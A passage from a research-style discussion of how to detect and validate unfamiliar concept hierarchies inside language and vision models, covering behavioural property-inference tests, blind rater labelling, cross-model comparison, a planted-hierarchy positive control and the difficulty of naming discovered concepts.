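Researchers can test how language models extend a new fact from one concept to another. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, told four models that members of a category had an invented property and asked whether something else had it too (if birds are "daxable", are robins?). Half of the questions paired a category with one of its members, and the rest paired it with a non-member that was sometimes very similar (a bee, for birds) and sometimes not (a cabinet).

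The models gave the answer that fits the taxonomy in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Their answers also correlated with similarity, at 0.59 to 0.68 for a measure based on human odd-one-out choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for one based on word senses in text. The part of the activations identified as responsible for these answers reflected both taxonomy and similarity.

An unfamiliar hierarchy would have to improve on both of these predictors. The best place to look for one is among the model's answers that neither predictor explains. If a model repeatedly extended new properties from hawks to sharks but not to pigeons, and a recovered subtree had predicted this, that would be good reason to take the subtree seriously, however odd it looked.

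#### Blind labelling

Raters should see the unfamiliar subtrees mixed with familiar ones and with random sets of latents, without knowing which is which. Wittenmayer and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of parent and child latents, and Mahner and colleagues' raters didn't know whether a dimension came from people or a network. Neither study mixed in unfamiliar subtrees.

A useful version would ask raters to do more than name the subtree. Some raters would see examples from each branch, write a description, and then sort new examples into the branches. Others would sort the same new examples using only the description. If both groups succeed, people can recognise the hierarchy, and the reference taxonomy lacked it. If only those who saw the examples succeed, people can learn the hierarchy but not easily describe it. If both fail, the subtree is either noise or beyond what people can learn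 from examples, and the behavioural test is needed to determine which.

#### Comparing models

A subtree found in several models is less likely to be a quirk of one training run. Hu and colleagues compared 23 language models from six families and found that they arrange concepts in similar ways. How often words occur together didn't fully explain the similarity, and it collapsed when the researchers scrambled the context. They also used one model's data to predict, well above chance, how a change of context would move words in another model.

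The effect of context was also more similar among more capable models. Similarity to the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.78 with performance on a general knowledge test, but only at 0.31 with size. An unfamiliar hierarchy shared by capable models and absent from weak ones would therefore be especially interesting. However, models trained on overlapping web text could share its peculiarities. The "pool" grouping, for instance, might appear in any model trained on English captions. A model trained on captions in a language with separate words for the two kinds of pool would be a better comparison than another English model.

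### A positive control

If this procedure found nothing, the model might have no unfamiliar hierarchy, or the procedure might be unable to detect one. A positive control would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would train a small language model on text containing a planted hierarchy unlike WordNet's, then check whether the procedure recovers it.

One model could learn from text about invented creatures and objects whose properties follow an arbitrary tree. Each group in the tree would mix birds, fish and tools, and the text would describe the properties of individual members but never name a group. A second model would learn from the same sentences with the members reassigned so that properties follow ordinary kinds. A third would learn from text that assigns properties at random. A working procedure should recover the planted tree from the first model, something close to WordNet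 from the second, and no tree from the third. A fourth model could learn from text in which two grouping schemes overlap, to test whether the procedure wrongly reports a single tree.

Existing work covers parts of this. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on facts about 18 animals, but the animals belonged to ordinary classes such as mammals. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with known features that shared a small region of space. Dictionaries recovered the region but not the individual features, so they could also miss a planted hierarchy whose members are too closely packed.

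*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether dictionaries trained without labels can rediscover known concepts in a large image model. On photographs of everyday scenes, an ordinary dictionary had a reasonably good latent for about 26% of the labelled classes, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. Because most classes had no good latent, a search for unfamiliar hierarchies would probably miss many of their members too. The paper treats rediscovery as a preliminary step and leaves the discovery of unknown phenomena to future work.

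### The problem of naming

A sceptic could object that people will accept only groupings they can name, which must be ones they already understand. Researchers would then mistake a hierarchy very unlike ours for noise, discard it, and conclude that models organise concepts much as we do.

The objection applies to some extent even to work that aims to find new concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are suited to discovering unknown concepts, but in practice it defines concepts by natural-language descriptions, which excludes anything nobody can describe. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for concepts that only partly overlap with human ones. But it accepts that a word is not enough for understanding, and that a new concept has to be close enough to what the learner already knows.

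A dimension with a familiar name can also group things in an unfamiliar way. In Mahner and colleagues' study, raters found the nature of only about 9% of the network's dimensions unclear, compared with about 7% of the human ones. The researchers then tested the names of the network's dimensions by highlighting the relevant parts of images, generating new images and editing existing ones, and the results supported the names. Only a direct comparison with human choices showed that the "animal" dimension also covered cages and mesh, so people had named the whole grouping after the part they recognised.

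Much of the procedure avoids this problem because it doesn't need names. Researchers can identify a subtree by the index numbers of its latents and test whether it recurs, predicts confusions or appears in other models. They should therefore label subtrees after these tests, and should never discard one that has passed because it is hard to label. The chess study gives some reason to think that people can learn a grouping from examples before anyone has named it.

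The choice of test can still introduce human categories. A table of confusions between hawks, owls and sharks can reveal an unfamiliar way of grouping these animals, but not a grouping that splits the images within each class, such as one based on lighting. To find that kind of grouping, researchers would have to compare the model's responses to individual images or sentences instead of named classes.
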